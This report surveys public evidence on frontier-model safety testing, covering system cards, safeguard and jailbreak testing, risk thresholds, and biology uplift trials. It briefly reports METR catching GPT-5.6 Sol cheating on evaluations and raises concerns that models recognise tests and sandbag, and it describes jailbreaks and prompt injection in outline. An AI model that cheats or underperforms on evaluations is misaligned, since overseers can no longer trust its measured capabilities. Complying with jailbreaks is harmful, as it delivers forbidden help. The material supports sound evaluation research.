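# Public Evidence on Safety Evaluations and Content Filtering in Deployed Frontier Language Models

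## What counts as public evidence about a model's safety?

A large language model is a program that generates text, computer code and other output from statistical patterns in an enormous body of writing. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models can answer expert questions in virology and find flaws in widely used software, so developers test before release whether someone could use them to do serious harm, and add protections. Little of this work happens in public, so outsiders rely on the documents a developer publishes, reports from a few testing organisations it lets in, and what they can learn by using the product.

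The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, which Spitzer, Raji and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document to accompany any trained model. They intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), and their two examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Their chief concern was fairness, meaning whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. By July 2025 the concern had widened, and OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switch on extra safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages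 long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Developers also change cards after publication. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for those two models within two days, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists addenda alongside full cards. A caveat from the 2019 paper still applies, which is that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

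### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, the model is its parameters, the numbers set by training. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, so some protection is in the model itself. Customers use a larger system that also includes filters that scan prompts and answers, the company's rules for suspending accounts, and access tiers that let vetted users do more than the public can.

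The same model can be deployed with different safeguards and access rules. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A claim about what Claude can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which product was used.

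The best measurement of the gap comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. One of its tests measures whether, and how well, an AI agent will help someone get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio ran this test on several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship, all built on the same underlying model. A version without biological safeguards refused none of the requests. A version with its trained refusals but with the biological filters off refused 2.1%. With the full production safeguards, every request failed.

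Testing only the product would have found nothing wrong, even though the model had almost no protection without the filters, so neither result can be predicted from the other. The model's weak protection still mattered because an attacker may get around the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without filters.

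Test results can also make a deployed system look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models released in July, reports tests on prohibited content that were run without the system-level safeguards, so the recorded failures do not measure what reaches users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes judging a whole system, or a whole company, by one component examined alone as an abstraction error.

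Even a model's name may not identify the version that was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August, while users of its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July version. For a while, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two different models, so a test of one did not cover the other.

### The vocabulary of testing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not the public can get it to do it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed it in seven of ten attempts. Such scores are a lower bound on what the model can do because, as OpenAI acknowledges, better prompts or tools might draw out more capability. Testers call the effort to draw it out "elicitation".

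A safeguard test measures whether the protections work. OpenAI tested its filters on difficult examples, which were borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples. The filters' recall, the share of these examples they flagged, was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Because OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty, these figures do not carry over to everyday traffic.

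Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Readers also need to know how often the filter produces false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks, such as a nursing student's question about how a virus spreads. Even a low false positive rate adds up when nearly all requests are harmless. Hypothetically, if 100 out of a million requests were dangerous, a filter with 95% recall that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. OpenAI's table of recall figures has no column for false positives.

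Over-refusal looks the same to the user, but here the model itself declines a harmless request. On OpenAI's set of benign biology prompts, GPT-5.4 over-refused about 30% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. On the most severe prompts, where the model should withhold help, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 95.8%. Developers are always trading one kind of error against the other, and a system card that reports only one of the two rates doesn't show that tradeoff.

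Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, before real attackers do. Four private firms spent more than a month red teaming GPT-5.6, and OpenAI also ran automated attacks. Red teamers look for jailbreaks. If a model refuses to write a piece of malware but complies when the user asks for the same code as a prop in a novel, the second prompt is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without redesign, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

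The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and measured how many tasks an attacker could complete with it in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the rate was 83.0%, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the original safeguards on, the rate was 10.0%. It fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections.

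That attack success rate of zero applies to only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects to find more. An attack success rate means little without knowing which attack was used, how many tries it was given and what the attacker was after.

Results are called pre-mitigation when measured without the safeguards and post-mitigation when measured with them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish both, and complain that most published only one at the time. Their experiment on two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, shows why. Both models answered 70 to 75% of test questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, so a knowledge score alone would have ranked them as equally risky. But when the researchers rewrote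 the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

Many published numbers fall between pre- and post-mitigation. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 card uses a model that has its trained refusals but not the full set of production safeguards. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which exclude any question the model refused. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal-corrected score of about 61% on a virology test therefore describes the model's knowledge rather than the help a member of the public would get. Before interpreting any figure, readers need to know which safeguards were active.

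### Who writes the evidence

Most of the public record comes from six kinds of source, which differ in who wrote them and how much a reader can check.

| Source | Who writes it | What a reader can check | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Whether the stated method supports the conclusion; what changed since the last card | That the scores are right and no bad result is missing |
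| Safety framework (the developer's rules on which abilities require which safeguards) | The developer | The wording of the rules, and whether later cards follow them | How staff applied them in private |
| Risk report (a case about the overall danger from a developer's models) | The developer | The reasoning | Evidence that the developer holds back |
| Outside tester's report | A testing organisation, with access on terms agreed with the developer | Methods, dates, kind of access, and differences from the developer's summary | That the tested version matches the released one |
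| Public leaderboard | A testing organisation or research group | How models compare on the same test | That the models did not see the answers in training |
| Academic audit | Researchers, usually working through the public product | Often the whole procedure, which others can repeat | That the product has not changed since |

An outside tester's own report is stronger evidence than a developer's summary of the tests in a system card, but if the tester publishes nothing, readers have only the summary. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating so often that it did not consider its main measurement robust. OpenAI includes this finding in the system card, in a passage marked as its own summary, and adds the fairly charitable explanation that the cheating may reflect training for persistence. Readers can separate METR's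 finding from OpenAI's explanation because METR published a full report.

Testing time is also short. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. The model went on sale on 17 November. SecureBio kept control of its methods, though OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model.

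Brundage and colleagues consider even this kind of access insufficient. They write that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests, and that readers of public documents can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld bad news. They propose professional auditing with deep access to confidential material. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in this remedy. They also accept that some details should stay secret because they would help attackers, so fuller publication alone could never solve the problem.

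System cards also assess whether the model itself misbehaves, for instance by deceiving users or evading oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about fifty pages to this. These assessments matter for evidence about misuse when they affect trust in the other results, because a model that recognises a test, or deliberately does badly on one, can make a capability score worthless.

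### From a route to harm to a decision to release

Underneath its tables, a system card is an argument that a release is acceptable. The biology chapter for GPT-5.6 shows how the argument goes.

OpenAI starts with a route to harm in which a novice wants to make a known biological weapon. It hypothesizes that the main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the kind that nobody writes down. It then sets a capability threshold, rating a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

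Four tests then serve as proxies for laboratory skill, each with a pass mark based on how human experts perform. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on virology troubleshooting, where the mark was 31%, and 48.0% on finding errors in unpublished lab protocols, where it was 36.4%. It scored 43.5% on published protocols, below the mark of 54%. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, had the best score on the fourth test, but it reached 84.1%, against a mark of 80%, only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Because models in the family passed three of the four tests, OpenAI treated the whole family as High, as a precaution. Three harder tests address the next threshold, "Critical", which concerns experts designing new threats. No model in the family passed any of them.

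The High rating triggers refusal training, filters, account bans and special access for vetted researchers. OpenAI then tests these safeguards and writes up the results in an internal Safeguards Report. The internal Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, the company decides, and the public sees a summary.

A reader can check some of these steps much more easily than others. Comparing a score with a pass mark is simple. It is much harder to know whether laboratory skill is the obstacle, and if that hypothesis is wrong, the four tests measure the wrong thing. The final step is the least precise, because "sufficiently" is a judgement and the card does not give a recall or an attack success rate at which OpenAI would have withheld the model.

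A model can cross a risk threshold and still be released. In July, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity. By November, it had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were at Critical, according to a passage from the new card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it released Astra with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A higher rating changes the conditions of release, so as models become more capable, the case for releasing them depends more on evidence that the safeguards work.

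## What has each major developer published?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a long system card with each new flagship model that reports results on misuse, describes the safeguards and names the outside testers. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had reported about dangerous capabilities. Google covered most of the same topics as OpenAI and Anthropic in fewer pages, xAI was brief, Meta gave little detail, and three Chinese developers reported nothing.

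The table's rows come from that comparison, except those for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are as of November 2026. Google has since moved to Gemini 4 and xAI to later versions of Grok, so a row marked 2025 shows what a company disclosed then and does not describe its current model. A dash marks a point the comparison does not cover.

| Developer and model | Document and timing | Results on biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Filters and other safeguards | Outside testers |
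|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | System card on release day, 17 November 2026 | Yes | Described | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | System card, public within two days of release on 9 November 2026 | Biology and cyber | Described | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Model card, with more detail in a technical report | Yes | – | – |
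| xAI: Grok 4 (2025) | Model card dated six weeks after release | Yes, in about two pages | – | – |
| Meta: Llama 4 (2025) | System card | Mentions tests but gives little detail | – | – |
| DeepSeek: R1 (2025) | – | None | – | – |
| Alibaba: Qwen3-Max (2025) | – | None | – | – |
| Z.ai: GLM-4.6 (2025) | – | None | – | – |

### The documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), followed by a long account of the safeguards. The biology material fills pages 7 to 22, as Turner notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It took up five pages in the 2025 GPT-5 card, based on the page numbers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

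The extra pages describe more kinds of tests but don't always explain how to interpret the results. For example, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out unaided. OpenAI concedes, in a passage Turner quotes, that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

OpenAI assigns different subjects to different outside testers. SecureBio tested the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on biology, the security firm Irregular tested it on hacking, and Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in other people's content could hijack it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research examined alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and each has a section in the card.

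Some outside evidence appears after a model's release. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 went on sale. It reports attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

Smaller models may get an addendum instead of their own card. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix added to Astra's card on 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the card. It lists GPT-6.1 Terra as another addendum to the same card. OpenAI also corrected some health scores on 22 September because a misconfigured test had distorted them. Anyone citing a number from a card should therefore check its change log as well as its cover date.

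Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The card was public by 11 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card reports METR's findings on capabilities and a round of testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It also compares the biology results with those of Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic spreads its argument over more documents than OpenAI does. Its cards build on separate Risk Reports. For example, the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the August 2026 Risk Report. The 5.2 card presents misalignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, so a reader who wants the whole case for Mythos 5.2 also needs the older documents.

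Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was much shorter than Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's card had 12 pages on biology, while Google's had three on biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons together. But page counts are a crude measure. Google tested for chemical risks, which Anthropic did not, and published some details of its cyber and deception tests in a technical report and a separate paper.

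xAI dated its Grok 4 card 20 August 2025, six weeks after it had released the model. The card covered public tests of biological, chemical and hacking skills. Meta said that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help someone plan an attack with biological or chemical weapons, but it disclosed neither the scope nor the method of those tests. It described its cyber tests in outline.

The comparison found no published tests of DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Z.ai's GLM-4.6 for biological, chemical or cyber misuse, automated AI research, or scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims. This doesn't prove that nobody ran such tests. R1, GLM-4.6 and Llama 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Capability results would be especially useful for such models, because filters can't be relied on to make up for a dangerous capability.

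The comparison did not include Mistral, a French developer, or Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, but Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them.

### The thresholds

Each company writes its own safety framework, so two models with the same abilities can receive different ratings, and a rating is hard to interpret without the company's definition of it.

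OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could help novices create known threats, and Critical if it could help experts create new ones. In AI self-improvement, the April 2025 version defines High as having roughly the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

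A model meets OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also meets that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The three catastrophes OpenAI has in mind are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

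OpenAI's ratings have risen quickly. In July 2026, the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model at Critical in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also placed GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, at High in self-improvement. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at High in self-improvement.

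Someone still has to judge whether a model meets a written definition. In the tests behind the September rating, GPT-6 Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance. Irregular tested other targets and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Two successes fall short of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI appears to have rated the model cautiously. It presents its conclusion as a belief based on its evaluations.

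A Critical rating also changes how OpenAI handles a model before release. For models based on GPT-6 Astra, the company encrypted the stored copies, limited access to them and monitored every use in which the models could operate tools. It required new alignment tests before staff could use the models widely, and paused internal work that did not comply. These measures address the danger that the model itself might break into systems during development, which a filter on public traffic can't prevent.

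No OpenAI model has reached the Critical level in biology, but OpenAI has begun to prepare for one that does. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and it is developing four scenarios in which an expert uses a model to create a new threat. It keeps the details of its existing scenarios secret because they could help an attacker, though it has shown them to selected outsiders.

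Anthropic evaluates its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its 2025 cards describe tests against numbered AI Safety Levels, while the 2026 cards use CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. This division is similar to OpenAI's High and Critical. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and rated the risk from misalignment as low. In November, it concluded that the 5.2 models had not reached CB-2 and that the misalignment risk was still low.

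Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it. In the main exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That result supports the decision, but if the next model's plans score 5, readers will have no way to predict its rating.

He also rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the company's second autonomy threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. OpenAI accepted a High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in the corresponding area, but the two companies define their thresholds differently, so the contrast doesn't show that Astra is better at AI research.

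Cybersecurity ratings are even harder to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at any level in late 2025, and the 5.2 card still discusses cybersecurity outside its chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic does take cybersecurity seriously, since it is part of the reason the company restricts Mythos. But Anthropic has no label comparable to OpenAI's Critical, and the missing label isn't evidence of a weaker model.

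Google's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to give early warning that a model is approaching a critical level, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels its model card reported on. It crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks but stayed below the one for biological and related weapons. These 2025 ratings do not apply to Gemini 4.

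Meta and xAI took different approaches in their 2025 frameworks. Meta defined its risk levels by outcome. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario if no safeguard could prevent this. It would withhold a model that gave significant help but did not uniquely enable the scenario. Showing that a model "uniquely" enables anything is difficult, since an attacker might have found another route.

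xAI set a limit on what the model does, with its safeguards on, when someone asks for dangerous help. Grok was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Unlike most thresholds, this is a number that an outsider could try to check, but it depends heavily on which questions xAI asks, and a model could meet it while being extremely capable underneath. Neither the Grok 4 card nor the Llama 4 card rated its model against a framework level, according to the Future of Life Institute.

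### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The fullest assessment of these frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

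Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company combining the best practices found among all twelve would score 54%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors, but they would still miss almost half of the standard.

The gap between that composite and the median was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could borrow such arrangements from other industries without waiting for advances in AI science. In risk analysis, where the methods are still immature, the best available practices combined scored only 39%.

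Vague wording was a problem throughout. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2 concerns the same problem in a current card. If a company has not said in advance what would cross a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its commitments.

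Several frameworks also measured risk relative to what competitors had released. Under such a rule, a company can use a competitor's lower standard to justify lowering its own, so standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions, often without a change log to explain why.

A low percentage partly measures distance from SaferAI's own view of good practice, because one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier proposal on which they based the criteria. The researchers point out that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The study also predates the 2026 cards. It scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a company would get the same score whether it did more or less than its framework requires.

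## Could the models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

The models could probably help to a limited extent. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their recent models as able to help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. Neither has concluded that a model meets its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. On written tests of laboratory knowledge, the best models now score far above human experts. But in the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet.

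Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every method relies on a substitute. Some testers give the model exam questions. Others ask experts to probe it for dangerous ideas, or to use it to plan research on something harmless. The most realistic method is an uplift trial, which compares people working with a model to people working without one. Developers can repeat an exam for every new model, but one laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended.

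### Written tests

A multiple-choice biology test shows whether a model can identify the relevant facts. A very low score would be reassuring, because a model that gets the basics wrong can't explain them correctly to someone else. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since many of the same facts are in textbooks and getting an experiment right takes more than facts.

Troubleshooting questions come closer to the work itself. They describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to change, which scientists mostly learn to work out in the lab. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists three tests of this kind. One is a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model has to select every correct statement, so a guess is much less likely to be right. A guesser would be right 25% of the time on an ordinary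 question with four options. If a question had five statements that could each be true or false, there would be 32 possible answers, and a guesser would be right about 3% of the time.

The other two tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, are about mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which a model may have seen in training. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones, so a good score is less likely to come from memory. OpenAI uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, so the model has to find the problem without a list of options.

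In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio. The model scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass with shortcuts, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on quirks in the original questions.

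The newest models have not improved on every test, however. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the virology test and modestly better on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed and sees no distinct increase in biological ability. The gains were clearer in SecureBio's summer tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol set new records on three benchmarks (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

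OpenAI's own tests had a similar outcome. GPT-6.2 regressed slightly on the tests for the High threshold, which concerns help for novices, as Mowshowitz notes in reviewing the card. It made a small net gain on the tests for the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts creating new threats. The slight fall on the High tests is not reassuring, because a model can lose a few points and still far exceed a novice's knowledge.

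Mowshowitz also says the models may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. But Mowshowitz says this worry comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from these scores. He doubts, without much confidence, that either model belongs at Critical in biology.

Chemical weapons get less attention than the ratings suggest. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, but all eight tests listed under "Biological and Chemical" in the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum are about biology. Biology scores are a poor guide to whether a model could help with chemical weapons, which require different materials, equipment and skills.

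### Tests of original research

Someone trying to create a new threat would need help with research questions that have no known answers. OpenAI tried several ways of measuring how well GPT-6.2 could give such help, and Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of these methods.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict how an experiment will turn out. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 but not published, so the model can't recall them. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could save a researcher months of work on bad ideas. But with only 21 results, a few lucky estimates could make a mediocre model look good.

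EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a new computational method for predicting something in biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI checks the method's predictions against results the model has not seen, and grades its originality separately. It needs both grades because a model could make accurate predictions by copying a standard method, or get a high originality grade for a useless one. None of the problems is about weapons, but OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for.

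Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human guidance after the start. Unlike exam questions, the test covers planning over a long project. However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a good result would be weak evidence of what a lone novice could do in a garage.

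SecureBio's tests of multi-step work are easier to interpret because they come with scores. In one, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baseline in some cases. Another test concerns evading the screening of DNA orders. The same version scored 69.8% on it, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. These results are strong, but both tests take place entirely on a computer.

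OpenAI also tried a new kind of expert red teaming. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to seek sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with no specialist knowledge looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new or creative threats. OpenAI did not publish specific findings because doing so could draw attention to dangerous ideas.

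Expert red teaming can uncover problems that no exam writer anticipated, but its results depend heavily on who does it and how. In this exercise, two people deliberately asked vague questions. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns experts, who would ask precise ones. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that the model won't give an amateur a new idea, but much weaker evidence about what a specialist could get from it.

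### The Mythos 5.2 exercise and the dispute over CB-2

Anthropic's evidence on new weapons relies more on people. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-2 as the point where a model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which it considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold, "with some uncertainty". An exam can't settle whether a model can replace an expert, so for Mythos 5.2 Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help and had graders assess the results.

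One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without Mythos 5.2, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the card. In a second scenario, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. By that estimate, and assuming eight-hour working days, the teams did about 120 hours of work in 16 hours.

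No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the plan with the highest overall score. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, which, for example, cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how original a small change to existing work was. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Because such judgement is a large part of what an expert contributes, Anthropic decided that the model did not meet CB-2.

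The time estimate and the feasibility score measure different things. Longer, more detailed reports take more time to reproduce, even if the plans in them still wouldn't work. The 15 days is also the graders' guess, since Anthropic did not time a team working unaided, and participants who have just relied on a tool may overrate how much they needed it. But the exercise may also understate what the model can do. The teams reported significant problems with the products and tools, and Anthropic says the model did not necessarily cause these, so the same model could produce better plans with better software.

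Mowshowitz, who complained that Anthropic named no deciding score, thinks the company's general method is to collect a lot of data and then make a judgement call, which usually turns out well. He worries more that some future model will suddenly overcome these weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that this kind of exercise would give any warning.

Anthropic's criteria are partly visible. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. This implies a rough rule that a model stays below CB-2 while its judgement remains poor in particular ways. There is also a reasonable case against a fixed pass mark, because graders differ in strictness and a score of 5 from one panel might mean the same as a 3 from another.

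Still, the objection is right. Anthropic could name a provisional figure and explain any departure from it. That would leave room for judgement and let outsiders see when the standard had changed. This matters more because the threshold can change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the one for novel weapons.

### The laboratory trial

Unlike these exercises, a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, put novices in a laboratory. It ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

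The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had first received four hours of training in using the models. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, with little interference from safeguards.

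Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

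The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). With just nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about 2.6.

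The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the findings suggest a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. They also make a large benefit unlikely, at least for the models of that time and over eight weeks.

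This is the best public test of an assumption behind OpenAI's High threshold, that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill. The low success rate in both groups supports that assumption and suggests that mid-2025 models did little to remove the obstacle, even though they could already beat most virologists on written tests.

### Why exam scores and laboratory results diverge

Participants used the models heavily, so low use probably does not explain the trial's result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of participants uploaded images for the models to analyse. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

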